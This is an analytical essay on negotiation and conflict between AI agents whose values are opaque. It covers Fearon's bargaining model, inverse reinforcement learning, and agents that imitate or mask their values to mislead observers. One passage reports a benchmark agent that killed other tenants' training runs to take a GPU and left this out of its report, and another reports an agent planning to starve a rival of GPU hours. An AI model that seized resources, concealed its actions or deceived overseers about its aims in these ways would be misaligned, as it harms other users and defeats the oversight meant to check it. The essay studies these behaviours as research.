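# Credible commitment and negotiation between advanced agents with opaque values

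## The situation and the concepts needed to analyse it

Negotiation between agents with opaque values is a problem in game theory and, more recently, in AI safety. Two capable parties have to settle a dispute, and neither can inspect the other's aims directly. Economists and political scientists developed most of the theory to study firms, litigants and states. AI researchers have taken it up because AI systems now deal with one another on behalf of people and companies, and because even a system's developers can find its aims hard to determine. Each agent can still estimate the other's values from its behaviour, which is called value inference, or reading. The main question for anyone judging such a negotiation is whether better reading makes conflict less likely, and when it makes conflict more likely instead.

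Suppose two AI agents share a data centre. Agent A works for a company that designs drugs and agent B for a company that forecasts the weather. Another tenant moves out and leaves a block of processors idle for a month, and both agents have some claim to it. Either could start loading jobs, but if both do, the jobs will conflict, both owners will lose days of work, and one agent will still end up with the block. They could also split the month. But neither knows what the other would give up to win the processors. B may have a forecast that is worthless if late, or it may want the processors only because they are idle.

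Researchers have already reproduced parts of this situation in experiments. In *SCARCE* (2026), coding agents with separate tasks and hard deadlines bid credits for time slots on the one machine they all need. Each agent's bid is public, but its remaining budget and time are private, and it is instructed not to disclose them. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three agents competing for scarce hours on GPUs, the chips that run AI models. In one log, agent A reasons that if it helps agent C finish early, the two of them can use up the remaining cheap hours and leave none for agent B.

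Sometimes an agent takes a resource without any bargaining. *ClashBench* (2026) includes an agent that could not load a model because two other tenants' training runs were filling much of the only GPU. The agent at first took these for stale allocations. It later identified them as training runs, killed them, completed its task and mentioned none of this in its final report. The displaced jobs were programs with no way to object, so the episode is evidence of how readily an agent may seize a resource, not of how agents negotiate.

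Utility is a number representing how much an agent values an outcome. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent chooses by average utility, weighting each outcome's utility by its probability. In the data-centre case, if getting the whole block has utility 1 for A and getting nothing has utility 0, a fair coin toss for the block has utility 0.5. An agent's type is everything private about it that affects its choices, above all its values. A's belief about B is the probabilities A assigns to B's possible types.

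What matters in a negotiation is the type of the agent doing the bargaining, which need not match its owner's interests. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports 9,840 negotiations between language models, in which a buyer with private information about demand bargained with a seller that lacked it. The level of patience specified in an agent's prompt had the strongest influence on who got what, accounting for 90 percent of the explained variance in that design. An owner can set that patience freely, regardless of how much delay would actually hurt it, so someone who knew the exact finances of B's owner could still misread B.

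### Why fight at all?

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) gave the standard form of the puzzle of why two sides fight instead of finding an agreement. Fighting is costly and both sides know this beforehand, so some agreement should exist that gives each of them more than fighting would.

His example has two people dividing $100. If they agree on a split, each keeps their share. Either can instead start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of the whole sum. The fight is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so neither should accept less than $30. Every whole-dollar split from $31/$69 to $69/$31 leaves both better off than fighting. The bargaining range is the set of divisions that both parties prefer to conflict.

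In general, let *p* be the probability that A wins, and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be the losses that fighting itself causes A and B, as fractions of what the prize is worth to each. If both agents are neutral about risk, the deals that both prefer to fighting give A a share of the prize between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The width of this range is *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, so a more destructive fight leaves more room for a deal, and the range is never empty as long as both sides lose something by fighting.

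An ordinary sale has a similar structure. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), the buyer and seller each have a private reservation price, the worst price they would accept, and a deal is possible if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's. If it is lower, no price suits both, and they are right to walk away. But when the alternative to a deal is a costly fight, there is a deal both parties would prefer to fighting, so a fight between them needs explaining.

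Fearon shows that two sides can do better by settling even when both expect to gain more from fighting than it costs them, so this popular explanation for fighting is not enough. The fight is worth $30 to each person, but an even split is worth $50. Another explanation is that both sides expect to win. If each is certain of victory, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. Fearon accepts this arithmetic but asks how two rational parties could come to hold such beliefs, since only one can win and rational agents with the same information should arrive at the same odds. If they disagree, one of them knows something that the other doesn't, and the question is then why they don't share it.

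### What gets in the way of a settlement

Fearon's answer rests mainly on two mechanisms: private information that its holder has reason to misrepresent, and the inability to make binding commitments. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, a 2022 post written with Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton applies both to AI systems and adds a third, failure to coordinate. Fearon assumed that parties able to reach an efficient outcome would settle on one. Clifton assumes only that each agent maximises its expected utility given its beliefs, so two sensible agents can guess wrong about each other.

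The AI literature sometimes uses "conflict" very broadly. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) applies the word to any outcome among parties with partly opposed aims that could be made better for one party without making it worse for another. By that definition, an overfished lake is a conflict. A narrower sense is more useful here, in which the parties fight or carry out threats even though some settlement would be better for both.

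**Private information.** B knows how much it would mind a fight and how well it would do in one, but A knows neither for certain. Fearon shows why A can't find out by asking. If A demanded less whenever B said it was ready to fight, B would say so even if it would back down under pressure, and A would learn nothing. In Fearon's model, announcements that carry no penalty for bluffing change neither A's demand nor the risk of war, at least as long as A does not choose its demands at random. He finds the same problem in July 1914, when Russian officials told Germany directly that Russia would fight over Serbia. The warnings had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

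**Inability to commit.** A threat is a declaration that one will harm the other party unless it complies. A promise is a declaration that one will do something the other party wants, usually in return for something. Both can fail because the speaker may prefer not to follow through when the moment comes. The standard illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version given by Clifton (2020) in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, two players get −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing its own alone. A and B are in this position if they agree on paper to split the month but each can secretly take extra hours.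 A related problem arises when a party expects to lose ground over time. Its rival's promise of restraint may be worthless once the rival is stronger, which can make a preventive strike attractive.

**Failure to coordinate** can occur even when both agents reason well from their own beliefs and each knows exactly what the other wants. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. In Clifton's 2020 version, both get 0 if both swerve and −10 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. Driving on is the better choice for anyone who thinks the other driver is more than 90 percent likely to swerve, so two drivers who are both that confident will crash. For bargaining agents, the worst version is a pair of incompatible commitments, in which each agent commits to accept only terms that the other has committed to refuse.

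Fearon also considered whether parties fight because the prize cannot be divided, though he found this explanation less compelling. Processor-hours are easy to divide, and even for an indivisible prize the parties could toss a coin. In Fearon's $100 example, the toss is worth $50 to each party, compared with $30 for the fight. But the loser then has to honour the result, which is why Powell (2006) classes indivisible stakes as a commitment problem.

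Value inference could help mainly with the private information, and only with part of it. Clifton's definition covers both willingness and ability to fight. Reading B's values would tell A something about B's willingness, but not whether B has found a way to lock other tenants out of the scheduler. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, separates the two for a war between AI systems and humans, listing the difficulty of measuring AI capabilities and the uninterpretability of AI systems as separate sources of information failure.

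Reading the other agent's values helps much less with the other causes. Players in the Prisoner's Dilemma know each other's payoffs and still defect. Reading could help at the margin if it revealed that B cares about keeping its word, because B would then have different payoffs and might not be in a Prisoner's Dilemma at all. In Chicken, a driver doesn't know what the other driver will do, and knowing the other's values narrows the possibilities without settling the question.

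Partial progress on the informational problem need not make conflict less likely, even if full knowledge would prevent it. Clifton grants that perfect disclosure and perfect commitment might remove the informational and commitment problems, but warns that partial improvements could still make conflict worse. The post's example concerns commitment rather than information (more credible threats may tempt agents to threaten more often), and it cites only the Center's internal modelling in support.

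### The base game

A two-type version of a model in Fearon's article makes the informational problem exact. Agents A and B each value a prize at 1, and A wins a conflict with probability 0.5. Conflict reduces A's payoff by 0.1. It reduces B's payoff by 0.1 if B is a firm type and by 0.4 if B is a yielding type. Only B knows its type. A makes a single demand for a share of the prize, and B either accepts the remainder or fights.

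Conflict is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to both A and a firm B, and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 to a yielding B. So a firm B accepts any demand up to 0.6, and a yielding B accepts any demand up to 0.9, assuming that an agent accepts when it is indifferent between accepting and conflict. The bargaining range runs from 0.4 to 0.6 if B is firm and from 0.4 to 0.9 if B is yielding.

The only demands that make sense for A are 0.6 and 0.9. Demanding less than 0.6 gets A less without making a fight less likely, since both types accept 0.6. Demanding something between 0.6 and 0.9 makes the firm type fight, just as 0.9 does, and gets A less from the yielding type. If A demands more than 0.9, both types fight.

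| A's demand | If B is firm | If B is yielding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | B accepts: A gets 0.6, B gets 0.4 | B accepts: A gets 0.6, B gets 0.4 |
| 0.9 | B fights: A gets 0.4, B gets 0.4 | B accepts: A gets 0.9, B gets 0.1 |

Let *q* be the probability A assigns to B being yielding. Demanding 0.6 gives A 0.6 for certain. Demanding 0.9 gives A 0.9*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*), or 0.4 + 0.5*q*, on average. This exceeds 0.6 exactly when *q* is above 0.4.

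The risk of conflict therefore jumps when a slight change in A's belief takes *q* past the threshold of about 0.4. Up to the threshold, A asks for 0.6 and nobody fights. Just past it, A asks for 0.9, and conflict breaks out whenever B is firm, which is nearly 60 percent of the time if A's belief is accurate. As *q* rises further, the risk falls again, reaching zero when A is certain that B is yielding.

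The fight is wasteful because A and a firm B get 0.4 each, when an even split would have given them 0.5 each. A knowingly accepted that risk because the chance of getting 0.9 was worth it.

The threshold depends on what a fight costs A. The demand of 0.9 would have the higher expected payoff from *q* = 0.25 upwards if conflict cost A nothing, but only from about 0.57 if it cost A 0.3. Fearon proves that with a continuous spread of types, too, A's best demand carries some risk of war whenever A's own cost is low enough.

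Someone who knew *q* exactly still could not tell whether this particular dispute would end in a fight. *War Is in the Error Term*, a critique of Fearon's account, describes his conditions as necessary but not sufficient for war, and compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a coin came up heads. In the base game, B's type plays the role of the coin toss. An assessor can hope for a good estimate of the probability of a fight, but should distrust anyone who claims to predict the outcome with certainty.

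The game leaves out counter-offers and any uncertainty B may have about A, and its single take-it-or-leave-it demand gives A most of the bargaining power. These simplifications isolate the information that reading is supposed to supply. Both agents agree that A wins half the time, so neither has private information about strength, and A lacks only one fact about B.

Whether B is yielding or firm depends on its values. B's cost of 0.4 or 0.1 is the damage it would suffer in a fight, as a share of what the block is worth to it. Fearon is explicit that the cost terms in his model also reflect how much each side cares about the stakes. Suppose a fight over the processors would destroy $4,000 worth of B's work. If the block is worth $10,000 to B, the cost is 0.4 and B is yielding. If it is worth $40,000, the same damage gives a cost of 0.1 and B is firm. A could inspect every machine B runs and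 calculate the damage exactly, but it would still need to learn how much B wants the block to know which B it faces.

Other values also affect the bargaining range. Spite narrows it, because an agent that takes some satisfaction in its rival's losses minds a fight less. If an agent were spiteful enough to enjoy the fight on balance, there could be no range at all, though Clifton thinks such extreme cases are unlikely on their face.

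If B is the yielding type, it also has a motive to hide this. It gets 0.4 if A makes the cautious demand and 0.1 if A makes the bold one, so it gains 0.3 whenever A thinks it is firm. If B is firm, it gets 0.4 whichever demand A makes.

### The questions an assessor has to answer

Someone who must judge how such a dispute will go can work through these questions in order:

1. What does B's conduct reveal about its values, and how often would a reading of that kind assign an agent to its true type?
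2. Does B know that A is reading it, and would B gain by behaving as another type would?
3. Given what A now believes, what should it demand, and how likely is B to refuse?
4. What threat would deter B, and would A really carry it out?
5. Could either side do better by striking first than by waiting?
6. Do the two agents' values leave a bargaining range at all, or are they hostile whatever the terms?
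7. Can either agent restrict its own future conduct in a way that the other has good reason to believe, while its values stay hidden?
8. Could commitments that the agents make separately turn out to be incompatible?

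## Inferring an agent's values from what it does

An assessor has to start with B's conduct, and the standard method for inferring values from conduct is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to earn a high reward, a number that scores each step or outcome. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the agent's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. AI safety researchers took an interest in the method as a way for machines to learn what people want, but one agent can also use it to infer another's values. We assume for now that B does not try to mislead anyone, although an agent that knows others are inferring its values may disguise them.

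### From choices to rewards

The observer first records what B chooses and what else it could have chosen. It then assumes some link between reward and choice, and finally solves for the rewards that would make the recorded choices likely. The usual link is that B picks better options more often, but not always. If *r*(*b*) is the reward B gets from option *b*, the probability that it picks *b* is

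*P*(*b*) = exp(*η r*(*b*)) / Σ<sub>*b*′</sub> exp(*η r*(*b*′)),

where the sum runs over all the options. This is the softmax formula. The number *η* measures how consistently B picks the better options. At *η* = 0 it chooses at random, and as *η* grows it picks the best option almost every time.

Say B can queue for a fast processor or start at once on a slow one, and A sees it queue 80 percent of the time. Dividing one probability by the other and taking the logarithm gives *η* × (*r*(queue) − *r*(start)) = ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. If A assumes *η* is 1, it infers that queueing is worth about 1.39 more to B than starting at once.

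That equation contains only the difference between the two rewards. Adding 10 to both would multiply the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the same factor and leave every probability unchanged, so A can learn B's rewards only up to an additive constant. A doesn't need the constant to judge a conflict, because whether B is firm or yielding depends on the damage from a fight and the value of the block, which are both differences between outcomes.

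A wrong guess about *η* can do more harm. If *η* is really 0.5, the same 80 percent implies a gap of 2.77 instead of 1.39, because a strong preference that B acts on carelessly can produce the same choices as a weak one that it acts on carefully. The error cancels out of the comparison between damage and prize if the same *η* applies to all of B's choices, but not if B plans well about processor-hours and badly about fights.

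Some inconsistency in an agent's choices helps the observer. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that an agent that always takes its best option reveals which option it ranks first but not by how much. Noisy choices also reveal how strongly the agent prefers one option to another.

Sequences of decisions create a further ambiguity, called potential shaping. If B must return every block of processors by the end of the month, adding a bonus of 5 for acquiring a block and a penalty of 5 for returning it would not change B's behaviour, because the two always cancel. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that in one fixed environment, for agents that choose in this noisy way, behaviour determines everything about the rewards except self-cancelling adjustments like this one and the rewards for situations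 that cannot arise. So if nothing in B's surroundings could lead to a fight, A cannot learn from watching B there how B values a fight.

The hidden bonus would start to matter if the rules changed and B could keep what it acquired, which suggests detecting it by watching B under different rules. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that an observer can recover an agent's reward up to a constant by watching it pursue that reward in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, which set how much less it values later rewards.

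### Separating wants from mistakes

So far A has known how B turns its wants into choices. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) asks what an observer can learn without this knowledge. The paper is about human preferences, but its argument does not depend on the agent being human.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) splits an agent into a reward and a planner, which is a rule that takes a reward and returns behaviour. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to work out both. The paper's first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner returns that behaviour when given that reward. The proof takes one line, because a planner that returns the observed behaviour whatever reward it is given will always fit.

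Suppose B has given way in every dispute so far. B could be a yielding type that plans well, or a firm type that plans badly and gives up valuable blocks because it greatly overestimates what a fight would cost. It could even be a type that wants conflict above everything else but always chooses the actions least likely to cause it. All three accounts fit the record. Watching B in new environments helped with potential shaping, but it doesn't help here, because each account can include a planner that covers the new environments too.

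Preferring simpler explanations is a natural way to rule out the absurd third account, but it also favours some useless explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this preference by measuring an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. In one useless explanation, B wants nothing and acts only from fixed habit. In another, B wants only to perform whatever action it is performing at that moment. Both add little to a bare description of the behaviour, so in any reasonable programming language they are close to the shortest explanations available.

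Every sensible explanation also has a mirror image, in which B wants the opposite of what it seems to want and reliably picks the worst option for getting it. The mirror image is only two minus signs longer, so we cannot use simplicity to tell what an agent wants from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the useless ones because it has to specify how strong each of the agent's biases is.

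Their argument raises a problem for inferring values that it doesn't raise for physics, even though physicists also explain what they observe by two unknowns, laws and starting conditions, and could in principle push all the complexity into either. A physicist can swap positive and negative charge throughout and lose nothing, because every prediction stays the same. The mirror image of B, with its wants swapped for their opposites, also predicts the same behaviour, but an observer who accepts it mistakes a peaceable neighbour for one that wants to fight.

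The observer needs an assumption about what agents tend to want or how well they plan, and cannot get it from the observations. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and infer that people must share some because they often agree about one another's motives. The softmax formula with a positive *η* is one such assumption. It requires B to choose better options more often than worse ones, which rules out the mirror image.

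Assuming competence is probably safer with an advanced agent than with people, whose biases are systematic and well documented. The assumption can still fail, for example if B wrongly believes that the scheduler will reject its requests. B will then never make any, and A will conclude that B has no use for processors.

### Watching an agent respond to one policy

In a dispute, B's choices also depend on what A is doing. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study this in games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower observes it and responds. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random with fixed probabilities. The follower responds according to the softmax formula, using its expected rewards given the leader's policy. Its values are weights on features of the outcome that the leader already knows how to measure.

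Suppose B can wait, ask for half the block, or take all of it. Four weights determine its choice: how much it values processor-hours, how much it minds losing its own work, how much it minds destroying other tenants' work, and how much it cares about keeping agreements. By watching B respond to one policy for long enough, A learns how often B picks each action, say 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time. These frequencies depend only on differences in reward, so the three of them give two equations. With *η* = 1, asking is worth 0.69 less to B than waiting, and taking is worth 1.79 less than waiting. Two equations cannot determine four weights, so B may be holding back because it minds destroying other tenants' work, or because it expects to lose its own.

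In general, *n* actions give at most *n* − 1 equations, and A can recover *d* weights only if *d* of those equations are independent, which is called the rank condition. Offering B more actions helps only if they add new combinations of the features.

A only needs to know enough about B to choose its own policy well, which may not require all four weights. Bergerault and colleagues adopt this more modest goal and show that even it can be unattainable.

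A small example shows how. Each night A either guards a block of processors or doesn't, and B either leaves the block alone, which is worth 0 to it, or tries to take it. B may be contented, in which case it dislikes taking the block whether or not A guards it. Or it may be an opportunist, which dislikes only the attempt on a guarded block. With *η* = 1, the softmax formula gives these probabilities:

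| B's values | Reward for trying, with guard | Reward for trying, without guard | Chance that B tries, with guard | Chance that B tries, without guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contented | −3 | −3 | 5% | 5% |
| Opportunist | −3 | +3 | 5% | 95% |

As long as A guards the block every night, the two kinds of B behave identically, so A learns nothing about which kind it faces, however many quiet nights pass. But A's best choice depends on which kind B is. Suppose guarding lowers A's utility by 0.2 a night and losing the block lowers it by 1. If B is contented, A should dismiss the guard, because its expected loss without one is only about 0.05 a night. If B is an opportunist, that expected loss is about 0.95, so A should keep the guard. When A is unsure, it should keep the guard if it thinks B is more than about 17 percent likely to be an opportunist.

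Guarding on a random half of the nights would separate these two kinds of B, provided B knows how often A guards but not whether A is guarding tonight. It would not separate some other kinds. If taking the block is worth −5 to B with a guard and −1 without one, its average value under this policy is −3, the same as for the contented B, so both try 5 percent of the time. Once the guard leaves for good, this B tries 27 percent of the time.

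Bergerault and colleagues prove that no fixed policy avoids the problem. For any policy the leader picks, they can construct two value systems that produce the same responses to it but call for opposite policies from the leader. Their proof also uses a two-by-two game, in which the leader's payoff lies between 0 and 1. With *η* = 1, any policy the leader settles on falls at least 0.11 short of the best available against one of the two followers, however many observations the leader has. Because the theorem is about games constructed for the purpose, it doesn't show how common the problem is. The problem seems likely to arise in deterrence, though, because a guard works by making agents with different values behave alike.

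Plentiful resources can hide differences in the same way. The ClashBench agent that killed two other tenants' training runs did so when they were stopping it from loading a model. On a machine with memory to spare, an observer would not have seen it do that. Bergerault and colleagues also cite a result by Freihaut and Ramponi showing that an observer sometimes cannot even tell, from the set of rewards consistent with the agents' behaviour, whether their game is cooperative or competitive.

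### Varying one's own policy

A can solve this by changing its policy and watching B again. In the guard example, the two unknowns are the reward B gets from trying when there is a guard and the reward it gets when there isn't. Each policy gives A one equation, so two different policies are enough if A watches B for long enough under each.

The choice of policies greatly affects how long this takes. Suppose A initially thinks B is equally likely to be contented or an opportunist. If A guards on half the nights, an opportunist tries to take the block half the time, and five nights in a row without an attempt bring the probability that B is an opportunist down to about 4 percent. If A guards on nine nights out of ten, even an opportunist tries only 8 percent of the time, and A needs about 84 nights without an attempt to reach the same confidence. The more informative policy also leaves the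 block exposed more often.

Bergerault and colleagues automate this choice. In each round, their algorithm picks the policy whose response should be most informative about the weights, given its current estimate, then re-estimates the weights from all responses so far. They tested it on simulated anti-poaching patrols, where a ranger must infer what a poacher wants. The algorithm roughly matched or beat the alternatives, including methods that learned from patrols already in equilibrium with the poacher. However, the simulated poachers followed the softmax formula that the algorithm assumes, so the test doesn't show how well it would work against an agent that plans differently.

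Even an active observer can learn only at a limited rate. Bergerault and colleagues prove that, in the hardest games, any method leaves an expected loss of at least (*R*/44) × √(*d*/*K*), where *R* is the leader's largest possible payoff, *d* the number of weights and *K* the number of observations. Quadrupling the observations halves this bound. With 32 weights and 3,200 observations, the bound is about 0.2 percent of *R*, far below the loss of 11 percent or more in their two-by-two game. Whether A has varied its policy therefore matters more to an assessor than how long A has been watching.

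The algorithm achieves the same square-root rate, but the guarantee requires a warm-up period whose length grows exponentially with *η* and with the strength of the follower's preferences. The exponential factor is about 7 when the product of the two is 1 and about 22,000 when it is 5. An agent that nearly always takes its favourite option seldom reveals how it ranks the rest. This makes it harder to infer advanced agents' values, because the competence that makes it reasonable to assume they plan well also makes each choice less informative. The algorithm can run with a shorter warm-up or none, but the guarantee then no longer applies.

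An observer that can pay the agents can assume less about how they plan. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) considers a principal, such as the data centre's operator, that watches agents play a game repeatedly and adds payments to their rewards. The paper assumes only that the agents are no-regret learners, not that they follow the softmax formula. A no-regret learner does about as well over time as it would have by always taking the single action that was best in hindsight.

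With one agent, the principal keeps cutting the payment for whatever the agent does and raising the payments for the alternatives. On average, the payments cancel out the agent's preferences. If two actions are worth 0.8 and 0.2 to the agent, the payments average 0.7 and 1.3, so both totals are 1.5, and the principal can infer the difference in value from the difference in payments. As before, the principal learns only relative values, and halving the error takes about four times as many rounds. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with earlier results showing that a leader that can change only its own strategy cannot, in general, learn such an agent's values without knowing how the agent learns.

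The method has a serious drawback for studying conflict. When there are several agents, Zhang and colleagues learn one agent's values by paying the others to play each combination of actions in turn, so an operator who wanted to know how B values a fight with A would have to pay A to start one.

Probing can also interfere with an agent's own work. In *Strategic Inference in Stackelberg Games* (Hu, Ralston and colleagues, 2025), a leader moves along a path and a follower tries to track a scaled copy of it, where the scale is the follower's hidden aim. If the leader stays at zero, every scaled copy is also zero, so the leader learns nothing from the follower's movements. The leader therefore balances the route it would otherwise have taken against one that draws out a more informative response. The model includes this effect on the leader's own task but leaves out any reaction to the probing,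 because the follower is assumed not to know that the leader is trying to learn anything.

### When the test is itself a fight

The base game has a similar limitation. Both a firm B and a yielding B accept the cautious demand of 0.6, so A's estimate *q* of the probability that B is yielding stays the same no matter how many disputes end peacefully. A can learn B's type only by making the bold demand of 0.9, which leads a firm B to fight.

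Let *q* be 0.3. In a single dispute A makes the cautious demand, because the bold one would give it only 0.55 on average, and nobody fights. Now suppose A expects a second dispute with the same B over an equally valuable block, and B answers each demand without considering the other dispute. Two cautious demands give A 1.2 in total. If A opens with the bold demand instead, it expects 0.55 from the first dispute. It then knows B's type and expects 0.69 from the second, since it gets 0.9 if B is yielding and 0.6 if B is firm. The total is 1.24, so A opens boldly. The value of learning B's type has raised the risk of conflict in the first dispute from zero to 70 percent.

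The longer the relationship will last, the more tempted A is to test B. With ten more disputes to come, A gains by testing B even if it thinks B is only 6 percent likely to be the yielding type, when the test will almost certainly start a fight. They don't fight again once A knows B's type, but they would never have fought if A had stayed cautious and not tested B.

Probing might also provoke an agent that would otherwise have stayed peaceful, which the base game leaves out. If A suspends one of B's jobs for an hour to see what B does, B may be unable to tell the test from the start of a seizure, to which hitting back is the sensible response. If B hits back, A might take B to be hostile, even though A's test provoked the response and B was only defending itself.

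Trade is a gentler way for A to probe B's values without a fight. A could offer to sell B a few processor-hours and see what B will pay. In the earlier example, the whole block was worth $40,000 to a firm B, so if B pays the same hourly rate, A has some reason to think B is firm. This assumes that each hour is worth as much to B when it buys a few as when it buys a month of them, which may not be true if B's forecast needs the whole block. A also learns from prices only how much B wants processors. If B is spiteful, or would rather take a loss than give in to pressure, A could trade with it for years without finding out.

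## Allowing for an agent that knows it is being read

The methods so far assume that B acts on its values while A watches. If B knows that A will use the reading to set its next demand, each of B's visible choices both brings B some direct benefit and changes what A believes. In the base game, a yielding B gains 0.3 if A takes it for a firm type, so it should be willing to give up anything worth less than that to look firm. An observer who considers only the direct benefit will then attribute to B values it doesn't have.

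More data will not correct this error. If B always acts as another type would, its record will be the same as that type's, and A will only grow more confident in the wrong answer.

### Imitation

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) calls this conduct imitation. Stackelberg games are the leader-follower games described earlier. In the paper's example, a ranger divides patrols between two conservation areas. A poacher knows how often the ranger patrols each area and chooses which to attack. Depending on black-market prices, the poacher may be a specialist, who badly wants the wildlife in area 1, or a generalist, who values both areas equally. The ranger thinks the two types are equally likely.

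| Ranger patrols | Poacher attacks | Ranger gets | Specialist gets | Generalist gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 1 | Area 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Area 1 | Area 2 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Area 2 | Area 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Area 2 | Area 2 | 0.99 | −1 | −1 |

Against a known specialist, the ranger should patrol area 1 three quarters of the time. The specialist then expects 0 from attacking either area, so patrolling area 1 very slightly less leads it to attack there, which gives the ranger 1/2 on average. Against a known generalist, the ranger should split the patrols evenly, and gets 0.

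The ranger could try to tell a specialist from a generalist by patrolling area 1 60 percent of the time, since a truthful specialist would then attack area 1 and a truthful generalist would attack area 2. But a specialist who sees the purpose of this will attack area 2. The ranger then mistakes it for a generalist and switches to patrolling both areas equally. The specialist now attacks area 1 and gets 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 3 = 1, compared with 0 if it had been honest, while the ranger gets 0 instead of 1/2.

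Gan and colleagues found a remedy for this example that lowers the ranger's payoff by only 0.005. Against an apparent generalist, the ranger patrols area 1 very slightly more than half the time, so that a real generalist prefers area 2. To keep passing for a generalist, a specialist must then attack area 2, as a real generalist would. That is worth −1/3 to it, so it does better to behave truthfully and get 0. The remedy works only if the specialist has to keep pretending. If it could stop once the ranger had fixed the patrols, it would attack area 1 and still get about 1.

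Such remedies may be hard to find in larger games. Gan and colleagues prove that even approximating the leader's best policy against imitators is computationally intractable in general, although the same problem is easy when followers are truthful.

Imitation can also benefit both sides. Suppose the leader commits first in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs given earlier. A truthful follower would defect whatever the leader did, so the leader defects and both get −2. If the follower convinces the leader that it values mutual cooperation at 1 rather than −1, the leader expects it to return cooperation and commits to cooperating. The follower then has to cooperate to act consistently with the values it is imitating, and both get −1.

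In these examples the follower can only pass for one of a few known types. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) lets it invent any values. In one example, the follower in effect overstates its outside option. Suppose the leader, A, wants the follower, B, to stay in a shared arrangement. On nights when A keeps the processors and B stays, A gets 1 and B gets 0. On nights when A hands them over and B stays, A gets 0 and B gets 1. B could also leave for an alternative worth 0.1 a night. A truthful B stays as long as A hands over the processors on at least 10 percent of nights, so A gets 0.9 on average and B gets 0.1. If B behaves as though the alternative were worth 0.99, A has to hand them over on 99 percent of nights, so A gets 0.01 and B gets 0.99. The factor by which B gains grows without limit as the value of the real alternative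 approaches zero.

An observer can at least check whether B's responses are consistent with any values at all. An agent with fixed payoffs that gives the same response to two of A's policies should also be willing to give it to any random mixture of the two. B may fail this check if it improvises its responses, but a more careful B will pass and lose nothing by doing so, since Birmpas and colleagues show that consistent responses can achieve everything that inconsistent ones can. They also prove that the follower can always compute its best false values efficiently, so A cannot assume the calculation will be too hard for B.

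### Masking

B may be content just to leave A unsure of B's aims. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) shows how an agent can do this by giving up a little performance. It applies the method to a radar that hides its aims from the aircraft it tracks, because an adversary who knew those aims could predict the radar's behaviour and jam it.

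The observer in this case uses a test from economics, recording what B buys as prices change and asking which utility functions would make every purchase the best B could afford. Each pair of purchases gives one inequality. For example, the utility of Tuesday's bundle can't exceed that of Monday's by more than its extra cost at Monday's prices, multiplied by the utility an extra dollar would have given B on Monday. Any utility function that satisfies all these inequalities is a candidate. If B's true utility function satisfies them by a wide margin, the observer can identify it with some confidence.

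B therefore looks for purchases that reduce this room, which Krishnamurthy calls the feasibility margin. B chooses a masking coefficient *η* between 0 and 1, then finds the affordable purchases that sacrifice the least utility while shrinking the margin to at most (1 − *η*) times its original size. B hides nothing when *η* = 0, and its true utility function only just fits the record when *η* = 1.

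An agent can hide its limits in a similar way. *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) considers an observer that already knows what the radar is trying to maximise and wants to learn its resource budget. In a simulation with 100 rounds of probing, small deliberate breaches of the budget largely masked it, and more masking required larger breaches. This result concerns ability more than values, but if B can hide its budget, it may also be able to hide how much damage it could absorb in a fight.

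The simulated observer did not know that the radar was masking anything, and Pattanayak and colleagues leave an observer who does know to later work. That knowledge could matter a great deal. In the base game, a firm B gets 0.4 whatever A believes, so it has no reason to give up any payoff to mask its record. If only yielding types blur their records, a blurred record reveals that B is yielding. Even if A learns nothing from the blur, it keeps its prior belief that B is yielding, and a yielding B benefits only if that belief was below 0.4, the threshold at which A makes the bold demand.

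### What it costs to look firm

The effect of imitation on conflict depends on how much a yielding B loses by looking firm. Suppose A can see what B pays another tenant for spare processor time. The month's block was worth $40,000 to a firm B and $10,000 to a yielding one, or about $1,333 and $333 a day. A firm B that pays $1,333 for a day breaks even, but a yielding B that pays the same loses $1,000, a tenth of the block's value to it. Let *k* be a yielding B's cost of looking firm, as a share of the block's value to it. Buying one day gives *k* = 0.1, and buying three gives *k* = 0.3.

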